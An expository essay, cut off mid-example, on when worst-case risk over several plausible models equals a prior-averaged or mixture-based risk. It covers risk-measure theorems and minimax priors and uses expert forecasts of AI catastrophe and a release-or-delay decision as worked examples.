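# When worst-case risk over a set of plausible models equals a single prior-averaged estimate, and what this means for catastrophic AI harms

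## Two ways to report a risk when the right model is disputed

An analyst faces model uncertainty when they must estimate a risk numerically without knowing which description of the world is correct. A *model* here is a probability distribution over outcomes, together with the assumptions that produce it, not an AI model such as the one behind a chatbot.

Experts often dispute which model is right. Insurers who share losses from hurricanes and earthquakes use catastrophe models from different vendors, and Bernard, Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026), in *Optimal robust comonotonic risk sharing under operational constraints*, note that these models can assign quite different probabilities to the largest losses. AI experts similarly disagree about catastrophic harm. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that they hold two world views, one of AI as a controllable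 tool and the other of AI as an uncontrollable agent. People with such different views will reach different probabilities even if nobody makes an arithmetic mistake.

An analyst with several plausible models who must report a single number can give either the highest risk that any model implies or the average risk, weighted by how credible each model seems. For catastrophic risks, these two numbers can be far apart, so it matters when, if ever, they agree.

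### Chance within a model, uncertainty between models

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, uses a die to separate randomness from ignorance. An observer has seen three of the six sides, one with a star and two blank. The result of a roll is uncertain both because the die lands at random and because the observer doesn't know what is on the other three sides.

The die could have one to four stars, and each possible number is a separate model with an exact chance of rolling a star: 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6. The worst case is the highest of these, 4/6, or about 67%. Unlike the worst case, the average depends on how likely the unseen sides are to have stars. If each unseen side is as likely as not to have one, the average chance of rolling a star is 2.5/6, or about 42%. If the unseen sides have stars at the same rate as the seen ones, one in three, the average is 33%, which is Lohn's own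 estimate.

*Model Uncertainty* (Marinacci, 2015) distinguishes physical uncertainty, which is the chance within a model, from epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about which model is right. Economists also use the word *ambiguity* for doubt about which probabilities are right. In one of Marinacci's examples, John, a 70-year-old smoker, wants to know his probability of a heart attack in the next ten years. Using the same cholesterol and blood pressure, five medical institutions estimate it at 25%, 27%, 25%, 53% and 50%.

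The *model set* is the collection of models that John treats as plausible, and a *prior* is a set of weights on those models that sum to one. With equal weights on the five sources, John's average risk is 36%. But two of the sources give the same 25%, and Marinacci counts these as a single model. Equal weights on the four distinct models give an average of about 39%. The worst case is 53% either way. Choosing a prior therefore requires judging what makes two models different, as well as how far to trust each one.

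An analyst can also average the models themselves, outcome by outcome, using the prior's weights. This gives a single probability distribution, the *mixture*, which Bayesian statisticians call the predictive distribution. A *risk measure* is a rule that turns a distribution of losses into one number, such as the probability of catastrophe or the expected loss.

### Two models of catastrophe

Suppose the set contains two models of what AI will do, an optimistic one in which the probability of catastrophe is 0.1% and a pessimistic one in which it is 25%. These figures are the initial median forecasts of the sceptical and concerned groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. A group's median is not strictly a model, because members of a group reason in different ways, but it is enough for the arithmetic.

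The worst case is 25%. Equal weights give an average of 12.55%. If the pessimistic model has weight *w*, the average is 0.1% + *w* × 24.9%.

| Weight on the pessimistic model | Averaged risk | Distance below the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.59% | 22.41 points |
| 50% | 12.55% | 12.45 points |
| 80% | 20.02% | 4.98 points |
| 90% | 22.51% | 2.49 points |
| 99% | 24.75% | 0.25 points |
| 100% | 25.00% | 0 |

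The optimistic model adds almost nothing to the average, so the average is always close to 25% multiplied by *w*. It reaches 22.5%, within a tenth of the worst case, only when the pessimistic model has about 90% of the weight. A reader who sees only "12.55%" therefore learns mostly how the analyst divided the weights.

### Three quantities, and when they coincide

Write P_θ for the model with label θ, ν for the prior and ρ for the risk measure. Cuchiero, Gazzani and Klein (2022), in *Risk measures under model uncertainty*, use much the same notation, and suggest reading the prior as the beliefs of a financial regulator. Three quantities need separate names:

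- the *worst-case risk*, sup ρ(P_θ), taken over all θ in the model set;
- the *average of the risks*, ∫ ρ(P_θ) dν(θ);
- the *risk of the mixture*, ρ(∫ P_θ dν(θ)).

When the set of models is finite, the supremum, or least upper bound, is the largest value, and the integrals are weighted sums. The analyst gets the average of the risks by computing a risk under each model and averaging the results, and gets the risk of the mixture by averaging the models first and computing a single risk.

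When ρ is the probability of a catastrophe C, the order makes no difference, by the definition of the mixture:

∫ P_θ(C) dν(θ) = (∫ P_θ dν(θ))(C).

When ρ is the expectation of a loss L(s) over finitely many outcomes s, it is enough to swap two sums:

Σ_θ ν(θ) Σ_s L(s) P_θ(s) = Σ_s L(s) Σ_θ ν(θ) P_θ(s).

The left side is the average of the expected losses, and the right side is the expected loss under the mixture, so the 12.55% in the example is both the average of the two models' risks and the risk under their mixture.

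This convenience does not extend to risk measures in general. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, prove a result in the other direction. If the plain average of the model-by-model figures always matches the same measure applied to some single model, then the measure must be the expectation and the single model must be the mixture. (A probability counts as an expectation: it is the expected value of a loss of 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it does not.)

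The example shows that the identity fails for *value at risk*, an ordinary financial measure. Value at risk is the smallest loss that is exceeded with no more than a chosen small probability, say 5%. Suppose the loss is 1 in a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The optimistic model gives catastrophe a probability of only 0.1%, so its value at risk is 0. The pessimistic model gives it 25%, so its value at risk is 1. The average of the two is 0.5. But the equal mixture of the models gives catastrophe a probability of 12.55%, which is above 5%, so the mixture's value at risk is 1. This equals the worst case even though the pessimistic model has only half the weight. Cuchiero and colleagues prove theorems of this kind, in which averaging the models reproduces the worst case, for specially constructed families of risk measures.

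For probabilities and expectations no such coincidence is available. Let M be the worst-case risk, and assume it is finite. The shortfall of the average is

M − ∫ ρ(P_θ) dν(θ) = ∫ (M − ρ(P_θ)) dν(θ).

No model's risk exceeds M, so the integrand on the right is never negative, and the integral is zero only if the prior puts all its weight on models whose risk is exactly M. In the two-model case, the shortfall is 24.9% × (1 − *w*), which is zero only when *w* = 1. Every prior meets the condition if all the models have the same risk, but none does if no model's risk equals the supremum M, as in an endless list of models with risks of 24%, 24.9%, 24.99% and so on.

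Bernard and colleagues find the same pattern in reinsurance. They look for a way to divide a large loss so that the highest total risk under any of several catastrophe models is as low as possible. The prices that support their solution depend only on the models that give that highest risk.

A prior can reproduce the worst-case probability of catastrophe, 25%, only by putting all its weight on the most pessimistic model, so it can't reflect any belief that a more optimistic model might be right. An analyst who gives the optimistic model even a one-in-ten chance of being right will get an average below 25%.

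### What "equal" can mean

So far, "equal" has meant that two numbers match. Many users of a risk report care more about a limit or a decision than about the number, and whether the two methods agree can depend on which of these we compare.

If a regulator sets a limit on the probability of catastrophe, the choice between reporting the worst case and the equal-weight average matters only if the limit lies between the two figures. With a limit of 30%, the worst case of 25% and the average of 12.55% both pass. With a limit of 20%, the worst case fails and the average passes. To push the average over 20%, the analyst would have to put about 80% of the weight on the pessimistic model. Both limits would be far too lax for a real catastrophe and are chosen only to fit the two models.

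*The Epistemic Risk of Risk* (Assa, 2026) separates claims that an institution may certify from claims that it may only act on provisionally. In the simplest version of the framework, an institution may certify a claim if it holds in every state of affairs that the evidence leaves open. It may therefore certify that the risk is below 30%, which holds under both models. It may not certify that the risk is below 20%, or the denial of that claim, because the two models disagree about it: the claim holds under the optimistic model and fails under the pessimistic one. Certifying that the risk is below a limit thus requires a worst-case figure below that limit. An average below the limit is not enough, because the risk may still breach the limit under one of the models.

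The two figures can lead to the same decision or to different ones, depending on the price of a safeguard. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units and the safeguard would remove the risk entirely. Without it, the expected loss is 25 units in the worst case and 12.55 on average. At a price of 5 units, the safeguard is worth buying on either figure. At a price of 20, an analyst who uses the worst case would buy it, and one who uses the average would not.

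The two methods can also agree on the risk of one option and still recommend different options. Call the original course of action A, with a risk of 0.1% under the optimistic model and 25% under the pessimistic one. Now add a course B with a risk of 30% under the optimistic model and 1% under the pessimistic one, perhaps because B gives up a use of AI that is protective under the optimistic model. The worst case is 25% for A and 30% for B, so a worst-case analyst chooses A. A prior with all its weight on the pessimistic model also gives A a risk of 25%, but it gives B a risk of 1%, so an analyst using that prior chooses B. A prior that matches the worst case for one option may not match it for another, because different models can be worst for different options. Minimax theorems give conditions under which some prior, known as the least favourable prior, does support the worst-case choice.

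### The appeal of each method

If society can accept a 25% risk, the worst-case figure guarantees that it can accept the risk whichever of the two models is right, and nobody has to settle how credible each model is. This is an advantage when experts have argued for months without changing one another's minds. Adding a model to the set can also raise the worst case but never lower it. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2021), in *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty*, call this property uncertainty aversion and point out that averages lack it. For example, adding a second optimistic model at 0.1% and weighting all three equally lowers the average from 12.55% to 8.4%, while the worst case stays at 25%.

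Fadina and colleagues write that it may be desirable to lower the assessment if a loss looks safe under a newly considered scenario, so they do not treat this as simply a defect of averaging. Both methods can also be manipulated. Someone can lower the average by adding reassuring models, or raise the worst case by adding a single alarming one.

The argument for averaging is that it takes into account how credible each model is, which the worst case ignores. The pessimistic model has the same effect on the worst-case figure whether the analyst thinks it 90% or 2% likely to be right. Righi and Targino (2026), in *Robust risk measures*, object that worst-case figures are often overly conservative and neglect the more plausible models. They study uncertainty about the size of a loss rather than its probabilities, but their numerical example is relevant to this objection. As they widened the range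 of possibilities, the worst case rose linearly and their weighted average rose more slowly.

*Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) also supports averaging. It proves that decisions based on model averaging are optimal if the process behind the data is among the candidate models. By the law of total expectation, overall expected loss is the average of the expected losses under each model, so the action that minimises one minimises the other. The decision is still only as good as the prior, and for AI catastrophe there is no record of past catastrophes to correct the prior.

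An average doesn't show how far the models disagree. A figure of 12.55% could come from models at 0.1% and 25%, or from two models that both give roughly 12.55%. Marinacci compares two sets of models. In one, every model treats the event as either certain or impossible, and in the other, every model gives a probability close to 50%. With uniform priors, both sets average to 50%. Van Oosten and Wang show the same thing happening over time. An observer who starts with no idea how often an event occurs, and then sees it happen in five trials out of ten, has a predictive probability of 50% before and after, despite having learned a lot. Lohn accordingly recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against.

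Neither method protects against a set of models that leaves out the true one. *Three Layers of Uncertainty*, an experimental study of decision-making, treats this possibility as a third layer of uncertainty, separate from chance within a model and doubt about which model is right. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), on low-probability, high-stakes risks, argues that even the most extreme assumptions compatible with known data are not enough, because the theory, the model or the calculation may itself be wrong. An analyst can add a catch-all model for "none of the above", but must then assign it a risk. If the catch-all gets 5% of the weight, the original two models share the rest equally, and the catch-all's risk can be anything from 0 to 100%, then the average lies between 11.9% and 16.9%, and the worst case anywhere from 25% to 100%.

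## When the worst case equals the risk of a mixture: theorems on risk measures

When risk is measured by a probability or an expected loss, the mixture's risk equals the worst case only if the prior puts all its weight on the worst models. For some other risk measures, the two are equal under almost any prior. The simplest of these measures is the *largest possible loss*, the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability zero.

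Take two models of a hazard with three outcomes: no deaths, 1,000 deaths and a billion deaths. Both models give 1,000 deaths a probability of 1%. Model A gives a billion deaths a probability of zero, while Model B gives it a probability of one in a million. The largest possible loss is 1,000 deaths under A and a billion under B, so the worst case is a billion. Expected deaths are 10 under A and 1,010 under B.

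| Weight on B | Mixture's probability of a billion deaths | Mixture's largest possible loss | Mixture's expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| One in a billion | One in a quadrillion | 1 billion | 10.000001 |
| 1% | One in 100 million | 1 billion | 20 |
| 50% | One in 2 million | 1 billion | 510 |
| 100% | One in a million | 1 billion | 1,010 |

The largest possible loss matches the worst case as soon as B has any weight, while expected deaths match it only in the last row. Cuchiero and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, two families of risk measures behave as the largest possible loss does here.

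### Building a risk measure from a distribution

Cuchiero and colleagues work with financial payoffs, where a high number is good. Everything below is in losses instead, which reverses the signs.

The theorems start from a rule R that turns any bounded loss L into a number without using probabilities. The rule must meet three requirements. If no outcome brings a positive loss, the risk is at most zero. If one loss is at least as large as another in every outcome, its risk is at least as large. Adding the same amount to the loss in every outcome raises the risk by exactly that amount. Taking the maximum of L over all outcomes is one such rule.

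A probability distribution P then enters through its *null sets*, the sets of outcomes to which P gives probability zero. The first way to make R depend on P is to let the analyst rewrite the loss on a null set:

R_P(L) = inf { R(L′) : P(L′ = L) = 1 }.

Here L′ ranges over all bounded losses that equal L with probability one under P, and the infimum is the greatest lower bound on their risks. Let R be the maximum loss. Under model A, a billion deaths has probability zero, so the analyst may replace that loss with zero, and the risk is 1,000. Under model B, it has positive probability, so the analyst must keep it, and the risk is a billion.

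The second way needs R to be convex, which means that the risk of a blend of two losses is no higher than the same blend of their risks. With a further continuity condition, R then has what mathematicians call a dual form:

R(L) = sup { E_Q[L] − α(Q) }.

The supremum runs over all probability distributions Q on the outcomes, E_Q[L] is the expected loss under Q, and α(Q) is a penalty. Each Q can be thought of as a stress scenario, with a larger penalty for scenarios that deserve less attention. An infinite penalty removes a scenario. If every penalty is zero, R(L) is again the maximum of L.

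To bring in P, Cuchiero and colleagues keep only the scenarios that P *dominates*. P dominates Q if every null set of P is also a null set of Q. In the example, B dominates A, but A does not dominate B, because a billion deaths is null under A and not under B. The resulting risk measure is

D_P(L) = sup { E_Q[L] − α(Q) : P dominates Q }.

Both R_P and D_P have an ordering property that most risk measures lack. If P dominates P′, then the risk of any loss is at least as high under P as under P′. This is because every null set of P is also a null set of P′, so the analyst has no more room to rewrite the loss under P than under P′, and P allows at least as many stress scenarios. If P and P′ have the same null sets, each dominates the other and the two risks are equal.

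The superhedging price, a standard quantity in finance, fits this pattern. It is the smallest starting capital that lets a seller cover an obligation with probability one by trading. A scenario with a probability of one in a trillion counts as much as a likely one, because the seller must be covered in both.

### The minimax equality between R_P and D_P

R_P and D_P do not always agree. Putting the dual form into the definition of R_P gives

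R_P(L) = inf over L′ of sup over Q of { E_Q[L′] − α(Q) }.

In this order the analyst fixes a rewriting L′, and then someone picks the most damaging scenario Q. Suppose instead that Q comes first. If Q gives a probability *q* above zero to some null set of P, the analyst can set the loss on that set to −*n*, which lowers the expected loss by about *nq*. Since *n* can be arbitrarily large, the infimum is minus infinity, and such a Q never affects the supremum. If P dominates Q, no rewriting changes the expected loss under Q. The supremum is therefore over exactly the scenarios that P dominates, and the value of the reversed order is D_P(L).

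Whoever moves second has the advantage, so D_P(L) is never above R_P(L). The two are equal exactly when the order makes no difference, which is what mathematicians call a minimax equality. (Minimax theorems for decisions have the same form, with actions in place of rewritings.)

Cuchiero and colleagues use a standard minimax theorem by Maurice Sion to get sufficient conditions. The outcome space must be compact, such as a finite list or a closed interval. The penalty must be convex and *lower semicontinuous*, which means that if a sequence of scenarios approaches Q and their penalties stay at or below some level, the penalty at Q is also at or below that level. On a compact outcome space, the smallest penalty function that represents R always meets the conditions on the penalty, so they can fail only if a different penalty function is chosen.

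Their counterexample uses the interval from 0 to 1, with P uniform. Scenarios that P dominates have a penalty of 0, and all others have a penalty of −1, which adds 1 to their risk. The position is a sure gain of 0.5, which is a loss of −0.5 everywhere. D_P uses only the dominated scenarios and gives −0.5. R_P also uses scenarios that P does not dominate, such as those that put all their probability on a single point. The analyst can neutralise any one of these by rewriting the loss at its point, but can rewrite the loss only on a set of total length zero. The loss therefore remains −0.5 at some point, and adding 1 makes R_P equal to 0.5. A regulator who accepts only positions with a risk of zero or less would accept this one under D_P and reject it under R_P.

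The penalty is not lower semicontinuous. Equally weighted point masses at n evenly spaced points converge to the uniform distribution as n grows, but the penalty is −1 for every n and 0 for the uniform distribution. Replacing the penalty with the smallest one that represents the same R, which is the constant −1, closes the gap.

This can happen even when the outcome space is finite. In another of their examples there are three outcomes, and P gives the middle one probability zero. The penalty is close to −1 for scenarios that give the middle outcome a tiny probability and 0 for those that give it none. For a loss of zero, D_P is 0 and R_P is 1. Changing the loss in the middle outcome has little effect on the expected loss under scenarios in which that outcome almost never happens.

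### From one distribution to a set of models

The worst-case risk over a model set is the supremum of R_P, or of D_P, over all models P in the set. For R_P, Theorem 5.6 of Cuchiero and colleagues gives two sufficient conditions for the existence of a single distribution P̄ whose risk equals this worst case for every loss.

- P̄ and the model set are *generalised equivalent*. This means that P̄ dominates every model, and that any event which is null under all the models is also null under P̄.
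- The set is closed under countable mixing. If an analyst mixes a finite or countable number of its models, with any weights, the result is also in the set.

For a countable list of models, any prior that gives each model positive weight produces a mixture that meets the first condition. An event has probability zero under such a mixture exactly when it has probability zero under every model on the list.

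The proof uses a 1949 theorem by Paul Halmos and Leonard Savage, which implies that, under the two conditions, the set contains a model P₀ with the same null sets as P̄. By the ordering property, P₀ and P̄ have the same risk, so the risk under P̄ cannot exceed the worst case over the set. P̄ also dominates every model in the set, so no model's risk can exceed the risk under P̄. The worst case therefore equals the risk under P̄.

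P₀ is built from a sequence of models chosen so that together they give positive probability to as much of the outcome space as possible. It mixes them with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and closure keeps this mixture in the set. If P₀ gave probability zero to an event that has positive probability under P̄, then by generalised equivalence some model in the set would give that event positive probability. Adding that model to the mixture would cover more of the outcome space, which contradicts the choice of the sequence. *The Theorem of Halmos and Savage under Finite Additivity* (2014) states the result in terms of mixtures. If any measure dominates a set of measures, then so does a countable mixture of the set's own members.

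Theorem 5.8 covers D_P. The worst case equals the risk under P̄ for every loss if the finite-penalty stress scenarios that at least one model dominates are exactly those that P̄ dominates. This condition holds whenever P̄ dominates every model and one model dominates P̄. Models A and B meet this requirement without any closure, because B dominates A and therefore every mixture of the two.

The theorem also states the converse, that equality for every loss implies the two collections are the same. This can fail when the set is not closed under mixing. Suppose two models each give all their probability to a different outcome, and every penalty is zero. The worst case and the risk of the equal mixture are then both the larger of the two losses. But the mixture dominates itself, while neither model dominates it, so the two collections differ. The condition in Theorem 5.8 therefore guarantees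 equality, but the two figures can be equal even when it fails.

The losses must also be bounded under P̄, not just under each model. Cuchiero and colleagues give an infinite list of models in which the loss is at most 2 under the first, at most 4 under the next, then 8, and so on. Under the mixture of these models, the loss has no upper limit. This could easily happen with catastrophes, if every model has some maximum death toll but no single maximum holds across all the models.

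### Why closure under mixing matters

Without closure, the mixture can be riskier than every model in it. Cuchiero and colleagues give an example using *expected shortfall*, the average loss in a chosen worst fraction of cases. For the worst tenth, its dual form uses the scenarios Q that give no event more than ten times its probability under some reference distribution. In their example, the reference is the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and it stays fixed while the model varies.

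When the fraction is a tenth, each of their models is uniform on an interval of length 0.05. A scenario that such a model dominates must put all its probability on that interval. But the interval has a probability of 5% under the reference, so an allowed scenario can put at most 50% there. No scenario meets both requirements. The supremum over an empty set is minus infinity, so every model's risk is minus infinity, and so is the worst case.

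Now let the loss be 1 between 0 and 0.2, and 0 elsewhere. An equal mixture of twenty neighbouring models is the uniform distribution, under which the loss is 1 with probability 20%. The worst tenth of cases therefore all have a loss of 1, so the risk of the mixture is 1.

The value of minus infinity is an artefact of the fixed reference. One of the models is uniform between 0 and 0.05, where the loss is certain to be 1, so its ordinary expected shortfall would be 1. The failure also occurs when all the values are finite. Suppose three outcomes have losses of 0, 1 and 1, and the reference makes them equally likely. If the risk measure is expected shortfall over the worst two-thirds of cases, no scenario may give any outcome more than 50%. Suppose also that one model gives positive probability only to outcomes one and two, and another only to outcomes one and three. Each model then allows a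 single scenario, a fifty-fifty split between its two outcomes, with an expected loss of 0.5. Their mixture allows all three outcomes, so its worst scenario is a fifty-fifty split between the two with a loss of 1. The mixture's risk is therefore 1, twice the worst case over the two models.

In practice, closure means that the analyst treats every blend of the experts' models as another plausible model, so the theorem's worst case covers the blends too. This does not change the largest possible loss, because a blend cannot produce an outcome that all the experts' models give probability zero. It can raise the worst-case value of other measures in these families, and a reader who wants the worst case over the experts' actual models would then get a number that none of those models gives.

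### Mixtures over a continuum of models

Many model sets cannot be listed because they contain one model for every value of an unknown parameter, such as a failure rate anywhere between 0 and 1. A typical prior gives each single value a weight of zero, so it is no longer obvious whether the mixture dominates the models.

Theorem 6.10 of Cuchiero and colleagues covers this case. Its main assumption is *continuity in total variation*, which means that models with close parameter values give almost the same probability to every event, with a single bound for all events. The parameters must also come from a reasonably ordinary space, such as the real line or a part of it. Under these assumptions, the mixture dominates every model in some set that has a prior weight of one. The mixture's risk equals the worst case over that set together with all its countable mixtures. This holds for both R_P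 and D_P.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the models that the mixture does not dominate had positive total weight. Then, for some ε > 0, a group of models with positive weight would each give probability greater than ε to some null event of the mixture, meaning an event with probability zero under it. Pick countably many models from the group that come arbitrarily close to every member, and let N be the union of their null events. The mixture gives N probability zero because a countable union of null events is null. But every model in the group is close to one of those picked, so by continuity it gives N probability at least ε/2. Since the group has positive weight, the mixture must also give N positive probability, which is a contradiction.

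The theorem does not cover models outside the set of weight one, and these may have a higher risk than the mixture. How serious this is depends on the prior. The same proof shows that the parameters of these higher-risk models form an open set, so a prior that gives some weight to every neighbourhood of every parameter leaves no such models, while one that excludes a whole range of parameters can leave many. Cuchiero and colleagues accept this and describe it as taking the regulator's beliefs seriously.

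Without continuity, the result can fail completely. Let each model put all its probability on a single point between 0 and 1, with one model for each point and a uniform prior. The mixture is the uniform distribution, which gives every point probability zero, so it dominates none of the models. The models are *mutually singular*, meaning that each gives probability one to a set to which the others give probability zero. If the loss is 1 at 0.5 and 0 everywhere else, the largest possible loss is 1 under the model at 0.5 and 0 under the mixture. The analyst could discard that model, since it has no prior weight, but a loss at 0.6 would cause the same problem. No single set of models with prior weight one avoids the problem for every loss.

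A similar problem arises in finance when the volatility of a continuously traded stock is unknown. A complete price path determines the volatility exactly, so models with different volatilities are mutually singular. However, continuity is not strictly necessary. In another example from Cuchiero and colleagues, uncountably many of the models are mutually singular point masses, but the prior gives these a total weight of zero, and the mixture dominates the rest.

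Mathematicians are still working on sets of distributions that no single distribution dominates. *Quantitative Halmos-Savage theorems and robust large financial markets* (2025) extends versions of the Halmos and Savage theorem to convex sets of this kind, and notes that the difficulty is finding a suitable topological setting.

*Dual Representation of Robust Risk Measures and Uncertainty Sets* (Moresco, Righi and Pesenti, 2026) avoids this difficulty by fixing one reference probability and treating two losses as the same if they are equal with probability one under it. It takes the worst case over a set of alternative losses that depends on the original loss, whereas Cuchiero and colleagues take it over models. This makes convexity harder to secure. When the models are fixed in advance, the supremum of convex risk measures is always convex. But when the set depends on the loss, a sum can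 be uncertain even if its parts are not. For example, an analyst may know the size of two hazards exactly but not how likely they are to strike together. Moresco and colleagues show that such a worst case is convex only if the largest uncertainty set that produces it has a matching convexity property, and they argue that uncertainty sets often have an opposing property.

*Robust quasi-convex risk measures and applications* (Centrone, Hitaj and colleagues, 2026) also fixes a reference probability, but drops the requirement that a guaranteed extra loss raise the risk by exactly its own amount. The dual form then replaces the expected loss minus a fixed penalty with a more general function of the expected loss and the scenario, which reduces to that subtraction in the ordinary convex case. Because D_P is built on the subtraction, its definition does not carry over unchanged to these more general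 measures.

For a report on AI catastrophe, the kind of risk measure the theorems cover probably matters more than their conditions about continuity and singular models. Such a report usually has a short list of outcomes and a handful of models, so any prior that gives each model some weight dominates them all.

### Why the weights drop out

The constructions R_P and D_P use P only to determine which events have probability zero. Everything else, including how bad each scenario is and how much weight it gets, comes from the rule R and its penalty, which the analyst fixes before looking at any model.

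It follows that two priors with the same null sets, meaning that they give zero weight to the same groups of models, always produce the same risk. Cuchiero and colleagues prove this by showing that such priors produce mixtures with the same null sets, and that mixtures with the same null sets have the same risk. For example, a prior that puts 1% on model B gives the same risk as one that puts 99% on it.

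The forecasts of 0.1% and 25% from the previous section show how much information this loses. Both models give catastrophe a probability strictly between 0 and 1, so they have the same null sets. Every measure of the form R_P or D_P therefore assigns the same risk to the optimistic model, the pessimistic model and all their mixtures. The worst case equals the risk of the mixture, but it also equals the risk of the optimistic model.

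Disagreement about weights matters only when it is about what is possible. In the example of A and B, moving the weight on B from 1% to 99% doesn't change the reported figure, but moving it from zero to one in a billion raises the figure from 1,000 deaths to a billion. Evidence has little influence on whether a weight is zero, because Bayes' rule reduces a model's weight to exactly zero only when the observed data were impossible under that model. An analyst who won't call any outcome impossible will always report the largest loss anyone has thought of.

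*Are reference measures of law-invariant functionals unique?* (Liebrich, 2022) largely rules out a risk measure that ignores the weights but still makes some use of probabilities. A risk measure is *law-invariant* under a distribution P, in the usual sense, if any two losses with the same distribution under P get the same value. Expected loss, value at risk and expected shortfall all have this property. Suppose a risk measure has it under two different distributions, and under each of them any event of positive probability can be split into smaller events of positive probability, as with continuous distributions. If the two distributions assign probability zero to different events, the risk measure gives every loss the same value. If they assign probability zero to the same events, and larger losses never get lower values, the risk measure depends only on the smallest and largest possible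 loss.

This result does not apply to the superhedging price, which is not law-invariant in the usual sense. The price depends on which outcomes require the seller to pay, not only on the distribution of the payments. But an analyst who wants a number that depends only on the distribution of losses and does not change with the prior is limited to the extremes.

### Risk measures tied to the mixture

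Cuchiero and colleagues have separate results in which the weights do matter. They fix a reference distribution P* and give a finite penalty only to scenarios that P* dominates. They call these risk measures law-invariant, by which they mean only that two losses have the same risk if they are equal with probability one under P*. Liebrich and Wang (2025), in *Eliciting reference measures of law-invariant functionals*, use the stronger and more common definition, under which two losses have the same risk if they have the same distribution.

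With this set-up, no distribution P can have a higher risk than P*, whether or not P* dominates it. R_P(L) cannot exceed R(L), because leaving the loss unchanged is one of the permitted rewritings. R(L) equals the risk under P*, because changing the loss on a null set of P* does not affect any scenario with a finite penalty.

It follows directly that if P* belongs to the model set, the worst case over the set equals the risk under P* (Corollary 5.10). This result does not require domination, closure or continuity. Corollary 6.14 takes the mixture as P*, even if the mixture is not in the set. It requires closure under countable mixing. It also requires that whenever an event has positive probability under the mixture, some of that probability comes from parts of the models that the mixture dominates. The point masses on the interval from 0 to 1 do not meet the second condition, because the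 mixture dominates no part of them.

The weights matter here because the risk measure can depend on the sizes of the probabilities under P*. For expected shortfall over the worst 1% of cases, a scenario may give an event at most 100 times its probability under P*. Liebrich and Wang show that one can also recover P*'s probabilities from the risk measure's values. If a loss of 1 occurs with a small enough probability *p*, its expected shortfall is *p* divided by the chosen fraction, so an expected shortfall of 0.1 over the worst 1% implies a probability of 0.1%. They consider a regulator who knows which risk measure a bank uses but not which probabilities it uses, though they stress that their results are theoretical and do not provide a practical algorithm.

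However, the equality holds partly by construction, because the risk assigned to each model also depends on the mixture. This is the case for models A and B when risk is measured as expected shortfall over the worst 1% of cases, with the mixture as the reference.

| Weight on B | Risk of A, tied to the mixture | Risk of B, tied to the mixture | Risk of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | About 2,000 | About 2,000 |
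| 50% | 1,000 | About 51,000 | About 51,000 |

The worst case equals the risk of the mixture in both rows. But model B's risk rises from about 2,000 deaths to about 51,000 only because the analyst finds the model more credible. Its ordinary expected shortfall, computed from its own probabilities, is about 101,000 deaths under any prior. The "worst case" in the table therefore already depends on the prior, so a sceptic who gives B a low weight lowers it along with the average.

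Some alarming models have no effect at all on the worst case, because the construction assigns a risk of minus infinity to any model that puts all its probability on outcomes that are null under P*. This convention is reasonable for a regulator who has already decided which outcomes count, but poor for someone who wants a worst case because they worry that the reference distribution has left something out.

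### What this means for a stated probability of catastrophe

Cuchiero and colleagues' ordering requirement is that distributions with the same null sets have the same risk. They note that the usual risk measures, such as value at risk and expected shortfall, do not satisfy it, and neither does the expected value, the most basic premium rule in life insurance. The two forecasts of catastrophe are enough to show this. Let the loss be 1 in a catastrophe and 0 otherwise.

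| Risk measure | Optimistic model | Pessimistic model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe (also the expected loss) | 0.1% | 25% |
| Value at risk, 5% level | 0 | 1 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% of cases | 0.02 | 1 |
| Largest possible loss | 1 | 1 |

Only the last row has the same value under both models. The theorems apply to that row, which shows only that both models treat a catastrophe as possible.

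A developer or regulator who states a probability of catastrophe therefore cannot cite these theorems to justify replacing the worst case with an average. Switching to a measure for which the equality holds, such as the largest possible loss, would not help either. If a safeguard cut the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 0.1%, the expected loss would fall by a factor of 250, but the largest possible loss would stay the same. It would fall only if the safeguard made the catastrophe impossible under every model with positive weight, which no safeguard for an advanced AI system is likely to achieve.

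## When the worst case equals a Bayesian answer for decisions: minimax theorems

A prior can match the worst case more easily when someone has to choose between actions. It then has to match the lowest worst-case loss that any choice can guarantee, and a prior that spreads its weight over several models often can.

Write R(θ, *a*) for the expected loss from action *a* under the model with label θ. An analyst who uses the worst case picks the action whose highest expected loss over the models is lowest. A Bayesian picks the action with the lowest average expected loss under a prior ν. The minimax equality is

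min_a max_θ R(θ, a) = max_ν min_a ∫ R(θ, a) dν(θ).

On the left, the analyst chooses an action first and then faces the worst model for it. On the right, an adversary chooses a prior first and the analyst responds with the best action against it. A prior that attains the maximum on the right is called a *least favourable prior*. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Least-favourable distribution* defines it as the prior that maximises the risk in a decision problem.

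Hoff's lecture notes *Minimax estimation* (2013) show that the right side is never larger than the left. An action's average loss under a prior cannot exceed its highest loss across the models, so every prior gives a lower bound on the best guarantee. The two sides are equal when the highest of these bounds equals the best guarantee.

John von Neumann proved the equality in 1928 for finite games. If there are finitely many models and actions, and the analyst may choose an action at random with any odds, the equality always holds. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, extended it to infinite sets under these conditions:

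- The priors form a convex set, and so do the available actions, so that a blend of two actions is also an action.
- At least one of the two sets is compact.
- For each prior, the actions that keep the loss at or below any given level form a convex set. For each action, so do the priors that push the loss to or above any given level.
- The loss at a limit of actions is no higher than the losses leading up to it, and the loss at a limit of priors is no lower than the losses leading up to it.

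Expected loss is linear in the prior, so the conditions on the action side usually matter more.

### Release or delay

A developer must release or delay an AI system that is either safe or dangerous. The costs, in arbitrary units, are as follows.

| | System is safe | System is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 100 |
| Delay | 20 | 10 |

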